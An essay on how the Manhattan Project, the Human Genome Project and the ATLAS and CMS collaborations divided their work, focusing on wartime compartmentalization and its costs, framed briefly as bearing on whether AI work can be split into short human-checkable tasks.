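# How big-science projects divided their problems, and the people who put the pieces together

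## The three projects and the terms used to compare them

Big science is research too large for a single laboratory. It takes hundreds or thousands of people, national-scale public funding and years of work towards one result. Examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA, and the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Nobody could solve the problems these projects faced alone, so the leaders divided them into parts, and most people working on one part saw little of the others. Can this approach solve hard problems in general, and who, if anyone, must see the whole problem for it to succeed?

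The question of how to divide a hard problem now also matters in artificial intelligence. A person can give an AI system one short task at a time and read each result before choosing the next, or give a long goal to an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, and let it choose the steps. Short tasks may well be easier to make safe, since a person can check each one and the system has little room to do anything else along the way. But that helps only if people can divide hard problems into short tasks. If they can't, anyone who wants a hard problem solved has a reason to give the whole problem to an agent.

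### What each project built

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the United States Army, with British and Canadian partners. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, about $28 billion in 2025 money. Major General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers directed it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos Laboratory in New Mexico, whose staff designed the bombs. More than 80 percent of the money went to building and running the plants that made the explosive material, enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State, and only a small share went to design. Nobody knew at first which method of making the explosive material would work, so the government's uranium committee recommended pursuing five technologies at once. The project produced two kinds of bomb, one using uranium and one using plutonium, and the United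 States dropped one of each on Japan in August 1945.

The Human Genome Project lasted from 1990 to 2003. Its main aim was to find the order of the roughly three billion bases, the chemical letters of human DNA. According to the fact sheet *Human Genome Project* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), one of its American funders, thousands of researchers worked on the project, and 20 universities and research centres in six countries took part in the sequencing. In June 2000 the consortium announced a draft that covered 90 percent of the genome, with more than 150,000 gaps. By April 2003 it had reached 92 percent with fewer than 400 gaps, and a later group filled those gaps in 2022. *Assembly of the Working Draft of the Human Genome with GigAssembler* (Kent and Haussler, 2001) describes the program that merged roughly 400,000 contigs, continuous stretches of sequence built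 from overlapping fragments, into the first public version.

The genome project is usually said to have cost $3 billion, which was the projected cost of a 15-year programme. NHGRI reports that most people think this is close to the true figure. The yearly sums in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* table, which cover only American spending, add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003. According to the department, human sequencing took only a small fraction of the budget. The rest paid for new technology, computing methods, research on diseases and on organisms such as yeast and mice, and studies of the ethical and legal issues.

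ATLAS and CMS are particle detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre underground ring in which two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide. Each detector surrounds one collision point and records the particles that fly out. Separate collaborations built the two detectors, which have similar scientific goals but different designs. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) dates the start of ATLAS to 1992 and counts nearly 3,000 experts at 175 institutions over 18 years. In July 2012 the two collaborations announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles their mass.

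ATLAS is 46 metres long and weighs 7,000 tonnes. CERN's *LHC the guide* (2018) gives material costs of 540 million Swiss francs for ATLAS and 500 million for CMS, although a CERN fact sheet (2013) gives 550 million for CMS. Tuertscher and colleagues give ATLAS a "notional" cost of one billion dollars. The materials figure presumably leaves out years of work by physicists paid by their home universities, which would explain some of the difference. Both collaborations have grown since. The ATLAS Collaboration's *The Collaboration* page lists over 5,500 members, and the CMS Collaboration reports over 6,000 people from 286 institutes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Physics' *The High-Luminosity era at the LHC* (2026), ATLAS recorded the collider's final proton collisions on 26 June 2026. Both groups are now rebuilding their detectors for an upgraded machine, which is due to deliver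 data from 2030.

### Division of labour, modular design and compartmentalization

A project can have any of these without the others, though people who write about large projects often treat them as one thing.

Division of labour concerns who does which job. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing large programming projects, Frederick Brooks described an extreme case, a ten-person "surgical team", an idea he took from Harlan Mills. One chief programmer specifies, designs, writes and tests the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues with him about the design. The other eight, including an editor, a tester and a toolsmith, do whatever makes the chief more productive. The team has divided its labour about as far as ten people can, but it has not divided the problem, because one or at most two people know the whole design.

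Decomposition means splitting the problem itself into parts that different workers can do separately. Modular design is a way of decomposing a product so that its parts meet only at agreed interfaces. An interface is the set of specifications that two parts must meet in order to work together. For example, the maker of a lamp needs to know the shape and voltage of the socket, but nothing about the power station. In software, Parnas (1972) described programming techniques that let someone write one module with little knowledge of the code in another, and replace a module without reassembling the whole system. His own concern was where to divide the system. Lecture notes from the University of Mississippi summarise his answer, which programmers call information hiding, as building each module around one design decision that may change and keeping that decision behind an interface that is unlikely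 to change.

Programmers call the hidden decision the module's "secret". Hiding it keeps the rest of the program from having to change whenever the decision does. The term does not refer to secrecy from spies.

A project compartmentalizes when it deliberately limits each worker's knowledge to what their own task requires, usually for secrecy, as Groves did on the Manhattan Project. The tasks may still depend on each other, and if a manager forbids two groups to talk, neither is likely to notice that their work is connected. A project can also divide its work into separate parts without restricting information. The genome centres worked on separate pieces of DNA, and the project's scientists made every part of the draft sequence public shortly after producing it.

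### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the standard answer to how separate the parts have to be. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) defined a nearly decomposable system as one in which the interactions among the subsystems are weak but not negligible.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Inside, walls that insulate well but not perfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start the day at very different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon wrote this as a table that gives, for each pair of cubicles, the rate at which heat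 flows between them per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for cubicles in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall.

Over a short period, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period the rooms do affect one another, but once a room has settled, only its average temperature matters to the rest of the building, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon thought departmental boundaries in an organisation play much the same role as the walls. If he was right, someone in charge of a well-divided project can get by with a summary from each department, without knowing what happens at every desk.

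That condition may not hold. Simon himself called near-decomposability a strong property that very few conceivable systems have. He argued that it is still common in the systems we actually meet, giving examples from chemistry, economics and social life but no count. A designed object may not be nearly decomposable. In a particle detector, one device (the electromagnetic calorimeter) stops electrons and photons and measures their energy, and a second device outside it (the hadronic calorimeter) does the same for protons and similar particles. But a proton begins to lose energy in the inner device before the outer one stops it, as CERN explains, so both devices record part of its energy. Physicists can give the two devices to two groups, but they then have to combine the readings to find the proton's total energy.

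Simon also had an argument for why it pays to build in stable pieces. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose telephones keep ringing. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If the chance of a call is one in a hundred for every part added, Tempus completes about 44 watches for every million he begins. Simon estimated that he needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (The arithmetic is a little hard on Tempus: it charges Hora five parts for a finished unit of ten, and correcting this brings the ratio down to about 2,000.)

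Another of his examples, a safe, is closer to the problem of dividing work. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Opening it by blind trial would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it would take only about 500, fifty for each dial. The click makes each dial a checkable piece, a part whose result people can judge right or wrong without seeing the rest. Without the clicks, the safe would still have ten separate dials, but giving one to each of ten people would not help.

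### Counting the interfaces

Every cut creates at least one interface, and the number of possible interfaces grows much faster than the number of parts. Each of n parts might have to fit with any of the n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible interfaces, counting each pair once. Ten parts have 45 possible interfaces, and a hundred parts have 4,950.

A hundred parts can have at most 4,950 interfaces, one for each pair. If the parts stand in a row and each touches only its neighbours, there are 99, and if they form a ten-by-ten grid there are 180. Engineers built CMS in 15 large slices on the surface and lowered them into the cavern, and 15 slices in a row have 14 joins out of 105 possible pairs. Counting joins can mislead, though, because parts may affect each other without touching. CMS is built around a very powerful magnet, whose field reaches well beyond the parts bolted to it.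 Everyone who designed a component for CMS knew about the magnet, but the expensive surprises come from latent interdependencies, which are links between two parts that nobody knew of when they divided the work.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Lecture notes on Brooks's book from the University of Colorado count 19,900 possible lines of communication among 200 programmers. If the programmers are regrouped into 20 surgical teams and only the 20 chiefs deal with one another, 190 lines remain between teams. Each team has at most 13 lines inside it, which adds at most 260, for a total of no more than 450. This reduction depends on each chief knowing the team's piece well enough to speak for it, and somebody still has to make sure that the 20 pieces form one system.

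### Two claims about who must know the whole

An integrator is a person, group or system that understands how the parts fit and decides when they must change. Brooks thought a large project could not do without one. He wrote that unity of design requires "a system architect to design it all, from the top down". He did not expect the architect to know everything. The architect decides how the system looks from outside and how its parts relate, and must leave others to build each part. At IBM, Brooks had seen more than 1,000 people work at the peak on the operating system OS/360, which he listed among the large systems that brute force had made slow, costly and incoherent. His evidence is his own experience of managing software projects. For the surgical team, he could also cite one small trial, which went well.

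Tuertscher and colleagues reached a different view from ATLAS. They argue that no single integrator knew enough to dictate the design. Instead, the project relied on interlaced knowledge, pockets of knowledge shared between specialist groups so that each knew some of its neighbours' work. ATLAS does have people in charge, including a spokesperson elected by its members and a technical coordinator who monitors the whole experiment. The dispute is over how much such people have to understand. If Brooks's rule holds beyond software, the Manhattan Project needed a few people who understood the work across its separate compartments, and it would have failed without them. If ATLAS is the better guide, groups that know enough about each other's work can find and fix the parts that don't fit together, provided they are allowed to talk to one another.

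## How the Manhattan Project limited what each worker knew

The Army compartmentalized the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories, blueprints and even its orders for raw materials. Oppenheimer won an exception for the scientists inside Los Alamos, which made working there very different from working elsewhere on the project.

### Where the rule came from

Secrecy about fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that gives the bomb its energy, began with physicists. In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on it. American scientists refused at first, but in April 1940, with Europe at war, the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them to withhold papers on fission. Two months later the government's uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a new body that organised military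 research. The NDRC expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, so it adopted security regulations that matched theirs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, these regulations required "strict compartmentalization of information" and a security clearance for every employee.

In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved the next stage of the work and asked for "absolute secrecy" in a short note. The historian Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. The Army took over that June and put Groves in charge in the autumn. Its Manhattan District, which ran the project, let people see classified information only if they needed it to do their job, and only as much of it as the job required. The District also told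 managers to organise employees into small teams where they could, and to stop each team from inspecting or discussing the others' work.

In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He wrote that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing ...". Telling people everything they need is as hard as withholding the rest, because someone has to decide what each person needs, and even an honest manager cannot allow for connections between jobs that nobody has noticed yet.

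### Why Groves wanted it

The first reason was secrecy, since workers could not reveal what they did not know. The project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were working on atomic weapons. Germany might otherwise have sped up its own work or sent saboteurs, and the Allies would have lost the chance to use the bomb by surprise. Groves also feared that a central spy network could reconstruct the project from stray phrases, names and places, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

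Besides guarding against spies, he thought, the rule "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting", since the project existed to make a particular product and not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. He wrote this after the project had succeeded, and there is no way to test whether it would have gone faster without the rule.

What Groves found when he arrived helps explain this second reason. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, describes Groves's dismay at laboratories that seemed to him to lack discipline and adequate security. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from 1965, Groves recalled that the scientists were nowhere near giving him anything he could build from. They were working at a normal scientific pace, and he wanted them to feel that everyone else was waiting for them.

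Histories of the project had emphasised the scientists at Los Alamos, who designed and made the bombs almost from scratch in less than three years. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) argued that Groves understood the scientists' contributions were crucial, but also that they were only one of many critical components. On this reading, it would make sense for Groves to treat a physicist like any other contractor, with a job to do and the information needed to do it. Goldberg thought highly of Groves as an organiser. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), a profile of Goldberg, credits Groves with dividing the work into digestible pieces and putting them back together. It also claims that only Groves and his secretary knew the project's scope, and that even the president didn't. The claim about the president can't be right, because Roosevelt had authorised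 the project and in 1944 told his officials to brief the leaders of Congress on it.

British officials who came to the United States in late 1942 thought that compartmentalization had already made efficient work impossible. They soon found that the Americans were also using it as an excuse to withhold information from them, a use Groves did not list.

Groves left one way around the compartments. At Oppenheimer's 1954 security clearance hearing, he testified that anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. But people could report only the delays they understood, and most workers did not know what the project was making.

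### How the Army enforced it

Distance helped limit what each worker knew. Los Alamos was far from the production sites in Tennessee and Washington State, and the project had other laboratories at Columbia University, Chicago and Berkeley. According to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*, scientists at the universities knew about their own part of the work but not about operations elsewhere. Production workers had no idea what their plants were for. At the Oak Ridge, Tennessee, plant that separated uranium with magnets, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Security staff had little else to tell people, so they had to ask them to keep quiet out of patriotism.

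The Army also broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could see much of the whole. Companies that supplied equipment were not allowed to manufacture an item and assemble it in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, their managers had to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no supplier could easily guess what the materials were for.

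At the sites, the colour of a worker's badge showed how much that person was allowed to know. The museum reports that construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists, who knew that the aim was an atomic bomb, wore white. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, each outlying technical area at Los Alamos also had its own list, and only people whose names and badge numbers were on it could enter.

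Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the museum. But the Department of Energy says scientists at Los Alamos needed Oppenheimer's authority and clearance from the security office to visit another laboratory. Until the autumn of 1944, residents there could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail, and security staff reviewed telegrams and listened in on some long-distance calls. Groves avoided writing things down because he regarded any paper as a security hazard.

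Laboratories that needed each other's results had to work under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves settled one with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium and reactors. The two laboratories could exchange only information that would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". Taken literally, this barred Chicago from sharing a result that only Los Alamos needed, though the negotiators presumably didn't mean it that way. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and had them do so by formal report, secret letter or visit. They could not exchange information about production reactors, military weapons or the timetables of the various developments. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or one designated group leader visited Chicago.

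When a question fell outside such an agreement, project leaders had to ask Groves or his district engineer for special permission. Even Groves's scientific adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. Within weeks, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, a physicist who worked part-time at Los Alamos, were complaining of poor contact with the other sites.

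### The exception at Los Alamos

Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy and a physicist from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories, was one of the first people to leave over compartmentalization. He resigned on 26 April 1943 after about a month at Los Alamos. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant trying to do "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back". He objected to barriers inside the laboratory and believed that security would also prevent effective contact with the other parts of the project.

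The American Institute of Physics' *Edward Condon*, a 1968 interview, gives a longer list of reasons. Condon remembered shortages of water and power, the lack of a high school for his daughter, pressure from Westinghouse to return to its radar work, and Groves's wish to put the scientists into the Army. By then he found it hard to say which had been decisive. Several of the reasons still involved secrecy. Staff could not contact suppliers directly and had to order through an office in Los Angeles, which caused delays, and Condon understood that Groves wanted everyone who came to stay inside the fence until six months after the war.

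Groves had planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as officers. Many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, and Groves backed down, though he kept the right to change his mind. Oppenheimer didn't necessarily dislike the military plan, but he insisted on free communication within the laboratory and accepted that this would mean tight controls on what left it.

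By June 1943 Oppenheimer had turned this bargain into a set of rules. Wellerstein describes his memo of 21 June as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most of the scientists wanted and Groves's need-to-know. People could see a document if it would help them work more effectively or make it easier for them to keep the work secret. This test was much looser than the District's, which allowed only what a job required. Los Alamos was organised in divisions, such as theoretical physics and ordnance, and each division in groups. Their leaders, scientists who knew the work, decided who could see what. A group leader could let someone see specific pieces of information. A division leader could open the files more generally to anyone with the right clearance by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of who had access to which secret documents.

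Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before talking, but he set no rules on conversation. Restricting it would have defeated the purpose of bringing the scientists together, and probably no one could have enforced such a rule among people who lived and worked behind the same fence. Scientists did have to lock up their documents, but they sometimes forgot, and night patrols confiscated about thirty a week.

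In May 1943 the laboratory also began a weekly colloquium where the staff discussed technical problems together. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, had suggested it, and the laboratory's governing board put Teller in charge. Groves objected that the meetings were a major security hazard and complained that there was too much talk about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale, and that people who understood the work would better understand the need for secrecy. The governing board obtained a letter from Roosevelt that praised the staff and stressed the need for security.

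The two men compromised. Scientists could attend the colloquium, but technicians and others without staff status could not. Groves still forbade any discussion of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, or of production schedules. The Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos, whose designers depended on the other sites for the uranium and plutonium in their bombs. Scientists could now talk across the laboratory, which met half of Condon's complaint, but the barriers between Los Alamos and the rest of the project remained.

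### Did the rule keep the secret?

The project seems to have kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan. Its leaders looked for Axis spies throughout the war and found no evidence of any. But it is hard to know how much of this was due to compartmentalization. Goldberg writes that the Germans thought nobody could finish an atomic bomb in time for the war, and could not imagine others doing what they could not. If so, they had little reason to look for one. Many scientists outside the project, however, said after the war that they had suspected a secret programme when papers on nuclear physics suddenly stopped appearing. In early 1945 a group of visiting Indian scientists asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee, and later claimed that they had simply worked out what was going on.

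The Soviet Union, an ally, learned much more about the project. Army investigators found about a hundred instances of probable espionage. By early 1943 counterintelligence agents knew that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to Communist Party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them to watch them. Within about a year another Berkeley scientist had told Soviet officials about the reactor process, some chemical data and the arrival of British scientists. In Chicago a Soviet agent who had trained as an engineer obtained considerable technical information from several employees before the FBI identified him in April 1944. Information escaped from these laboratories even though they worked under the Army's compartmentalization rule. The physicist Leo Szilard,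 who blamed compartmentalization for long delays, also doubted that it protected secrets, because "significant matters gradually leak through anyway".

The worst leaks came from Los Alamos, and the Army did not discover them until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British mission, gave his Soviet contacts details of the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave them material on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. Neither knew that the other was a spy, so the Soviet Union could check one account against the other.

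The spying at Los Alamos gave Groves a fair argument for need-to-know. The one laboratory where scientists could talk freely also lost the most valuable secrets, and a spy who hears about everyone's work can report on all of it. But Los Alamos was also where scientists were designing the bomb, so a spy there would have had more to steal under any rules. The strictest need-to-know rules would have kept Fuchs out of the colloquium and away from other groups' papers, but he would still have known about implosion because he worked on its theory. The compromise over technicians did not prevent spying either. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist at Los Alamos, also passed on secrets.

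## What the bomb project lost when workers saw only their own part

Leo Szilard doubted that compartmentalization kept secrets, and he was sure it slowed the work. Many of the project's scientists agreed. They had a stake in the argument, and some told their stories only decades later, but their accounts are detailed enough to show how the rule delayed the project and where other causes contributed.

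### The small bomb that Columbia missed

On 28 February 1944, while working at the Chicago laboratory, Szilard drafted notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's uranium research before the Army took over. The notes, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), list the delays he knew about at first hand, starting with an idea that he and his colleagues should have had but didn't.

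A uranium bomb needs concentrated uranium-235, the lighter of the two main isotopes, or forms, of uranium. It makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission at Columbia University, and another group there, with the chemist Harold Urey, was studying ways to separate the isotopes. That autumn the government prohibited groups doing related work from exchanging views freely. Its November contracts with Columbia specified that Szilard and Fermi should not learn about the centrifuge, a separation machine that the Navy was paying for. Szilard had discussed an idea for that machine with Urey earlier in the year, and the discussions stopped.

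To see that a bomb could be small, someone had to know how readily uranium-235 splits and also believe that people could separate it in quantity. Szilard and Walter Zinn had made measurements relevant to the splitting in 1939, and separation was Urey's subject. Szilard wrote that they would certainly have done the simple calculation if Urey had known the result and they had known that the government would support separation properly. Such gaps are hard to find because, as here, neither group has any reason to think it is missing something. A handful of British physicists who could discuss both subjects saw the possibility, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941. In December 1945 Szilard named three of them, Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Francis Simon, to a Senate committee. Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reports that Szilard said the British had been free to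 put "2 and 2 together".

Szilard took part in the events he described and wrote about them less than four years later, so his account is better evidence than most. But it includes other causes. He had the measurements and had talked to Urey about separation, so no rule prevented him from trying the calculation himself. He wrote that the restrictions had discouraged him so much that he failed even to write up the measurements. Some of his discouragement came from the government's decision in June 1940 to dissolve a committee of scientists under Urey after one meeting, because some members were not American citizens of long standing and Congress might later object. Fermi seems to have cared more about reactors. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited from Britain in the spring of 1941, he found that Fermi had no interest in bombs.

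Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany but saw no need to keep them from colleagues at the same university. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's published account of the project, he was the central figure among the refugee physicists who had asked their colleagues to stop publishing on fission.

### A Navy process that nobody had a use for

By the spring of 1944 the project's two big plants for separating uranium isotopes, both at Oak Ridge, were in serious trouble. Y-12 used magnets, and K-25 used gaseous diffusion, in which the lighter isotope passes slightly faster through a porous barrier. The Navy had another method that worked, thermal diffusion, but the bomb project was not using it.

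The physicist Philip Abelson had developed liquid thermal diffusion for the Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. In the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*, he called the equipment "ridiculously simple". Each column had three concentric pipes, with steam in the middle and cooling water on the outside. In the liquid uranium compound between them, the lighter isotope drifted towards the heat and rose, so slightly enriched uranium collected at the top.

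The leaders of the bomb project knew about the method. The government's uranium committee evaluated it in 1940. In the summer of 1942 Bush and his close colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, received reports on it and concluded that it would take too long to contribute much. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* describes a more thorough review early in 1943. The reviewers recommended expanding the work but did not want it to replace gaseous diffusion, whose theory physicists understood better. At about that time Abelson shipped twenty or thirty pounds of slightly enriched material to the project in Chicago.

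The leaders had mistakenly considered thermal diffusion only as a way to do all the enrichment. Abelson himself thought that reaching the 90 percent uranium-235 needed for a bomb would probably take several years, but he could easily raise the concentration from 0.7 to 0.84 percent. Late in April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves suggesting that Y-12 use this slightly enriched uranium as its starting material until engineers had solved the problems at K-25.

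This small improvement helped considerably because Y-12 could process only so many atoms a day. Out of every 10,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 70 are uranium-235, and at 0.84 percent there are 84. If the machines worked equally well on both, they could collect 20 percent more uranium-235 in the same time, so a quantity that would have taken six months would take five. The gain would remain if the material went through K-25 before reaching Y-12. As long as uranium-235 is a small part of the mixture, K-25 multiplies its concentration by roughly the same factor whatever the feed, so material that goes in 20 percent richer comes out about 20 percent richer. Abelson could also reach 1.4 percent, which would have doubled Y-12's output, but only by running a column for much longer.

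Groves saw the point at once. He sent a group to look at the 100-column plant Abelson was building at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, then gave a contractor ninety days to get a 2,142-column copy, called S-50, running at Oak Ridge. Steam was available because K-25's power station was almost complete. Eventually the three plants worked in series, with S-50 feeding K-25 and K-25 feeding Y-12.

Secrecy was part of the reason for the delay. Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work, and Abelson was not supposed to know how the Army's plants were doing. He knew only through what he called "a fairly good intelligence system of my own". In the 1966 interview he recalled making sure that someone travelling to Los Alamos had a copy of his report, which Edward Teller read and passed on to Oppenheimer. In the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, he says he was told to go to the balcony of the Warner Theatre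 at eight one evening with a summary of his work. There he met William Parsons, who took the news to Los Alamos. The two accounts may describe the same event. Either way, the Army's laboratory learned of the Navy's progress through an irregular channel.

But Roosevelt had also told the Army to run the bomb project without the Navy, and Abelson remembered intense rivalry between the services before the war. He said the Army side had tried to stop his work after Groves's first visit. There were real technical doubts too, because in 1942 Bush and Conant thought the other methods were making satisfactory progress, and a feed stage is much less useful if the main plants are on schedule. The value of Abelson's process depended on how badly K-25 was going. Few people knew about both, and those who did had been comparing them as competing methods.

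At S-50, high-pressure steam leaked from the fittings, and many of the operators were young servicemen who had never run a plant. Abelson thought that testimony to Congress had credited S-50 with shortening the war by seven days, at a cost of $25 million. By the arithmetic above, the plant would save seven days over only about six weeks of production, so if he remembered correctly, the project got a small part of the possible benefit. Starting earlier might have saved some more weeks, but only while Y-12 was running and short of better feed.

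### The danger in the water

The limits on sharing information with Oak Ridge also hid a danger to the people who worked there. Richard Feynman, then a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, recalled long afterwards in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that Oak Ridge staff were at first still learning to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained. Los Alamos kept sending instructions, and the measurements kept coming out wrong. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on visiting Oak Ridge to see for himself, although the Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

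Segrè saw workers at the plant wheeling a large tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified, and they said they would. He then asked whether it would explode, which nobody there had considered. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows down neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and slow neutrons are much more effective at splitting uranium-235. A far smaller quantity in solution can therefore start a chain reaction and give nearby workers a lethal dose of radiation.

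Feynman recalled that the Army first complained that Segrè had upset everyone by letting information in. Oppenheimer had Segrè go through the whole plant and note where material was going to collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so someone checking each room separately could have found both safe and missed the danger.

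A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the Oak Ridge staff only what to do, not how neutrons worked. Feynman refused, saying it was impossible for them "to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works" and that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Oppenheimer had told him to make the point about responsibility if the plant's technical experts were missing from the meeting, but Feynman used it to oppose the colonel's restriction. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman explained the physics, and the Oak Ridge engineers set up small groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning their plants.

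Rules alone would have covered the vats and boxes Feynman had seen, but they would have been much less useful for a building that did not exist yet. When he returned a few months later, two engineers showed him the blueprints of a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could let too much material build up. He couldn't read the symbols, so to find out whether a small crossed square was a valve or a window, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him the design did have a fault. He had found it by luck, but they could work out for themselves why it mattered.

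The plant's staff could not ask about a hazard they had never heard of, and Groves's invitation to telephone him about delays would not have helped them. This is true even though Feynman liked a good story, and nobody can prove his claim that the plant would have blown up if no one had paid attention.

The same kind of separation could also make people too cautious. Du Pont, the company building the plutonium reactors in Washington State, used the Chicago laboratory as a source of answers. Szilard said the scientists called this the "question-answer" game. If someone asked them for a safe distance between reactors, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions conceivable and recommend ten miles. He wrote that their answer would have been very different if they had been asked to balance safety against labour, materials and time. The site needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railway.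 Szilard thought it physically impossible "to transmit knowledge in the form of a well-wrapped package".

### Punched cards without a purpose

Feynman's other well-known story is about productivity. Los Alamos needed long calculations of how much energy a bomb would release. Stanley Frankel organised them on IBM punched-card machines, each of which did one kind of operation, such as adding or multiplying, and operators carried packs of cards from one machine to the next. The Army supplied the technicians, clever young men chosen for their engineering ability, and told them nothing about what the numbers meant.

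The technicians finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission from the security office for him to explain to them what they were doing. "Complete transformation!" Feynman recalled. The technicians worked at night without supervision, improved the scheme and invented several of the programs the group used. They did nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

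When the workers were told the purpose of their work, they also got a new supervisor. By Feynman's account, Frankel had become so absorbed in the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody, and spent his time making one of them print tables of a mathematical function that the laboratory already had. The group also began running two or three problems at once, each on cards of a different colour, which Feynman called one of the secrets of its speed. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, that alone could account for a factor of two or three in the ninefold improvement, leaving a factor of between three and four and a half for everything else, including practice and longer hours. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Feynman quoted a colleague who told him, near the end of the war, that the group was producing nearly two problems a month, which would make it about six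 times as fast as before.

Some of these changes may have come from telling the technicians more. Feynman said that "we" worked out how to run several problems together, and if the technicians helped, part of that gain came from explaining the work to them. The best evidence for this dates from shortly before the first bomb test, when the laboratory wanted one result within about a month, much faster than the group normally finished a problem. Feynman's wife died, and he was gone for three days. When he came back, he found several colours of card going round, although the rule was to run only one problem. The technicians told him to get out and let them finish.

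The technicians had noticed that an error on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, and spread a little further each time. So when they found a mistake, they kept the full pack of about fifty cards going and ran a small pack of about ten cards around the error. The small pack went through the machines faster, caught up with the main pack and replaced the bad numbers. Having a new supervisor can't explain this method, since he wasn't there when they devised it. Enthusiasm for the war wasn't enough either, because the technicians had to understand how each number depended on the ones beside it.

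Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman's group tested the procedure with a room of women using hand calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added, and another only cubed numbers, each passing her card to the next. They worked much faster than people who did every step themselves, and they matched the speed predicted for the machines until they got tired. Narrow tasks did not slow the work once someone had worked out the steps and each step was simple. The technicians later came up with a better set of steps.

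Abelson described a smaller case of the same problem with the pipes for S-50, which had to fit with great precision. He and his assistants had chosen materials carefully and thrown out any that weren't right. The manufacturers who made the pipes in bulk "couldn't be told too much", he said, and the quality fell. But their wartime customers also judged them on quantity and speed, so the pipes might have been no better if the workers had known what they were for.

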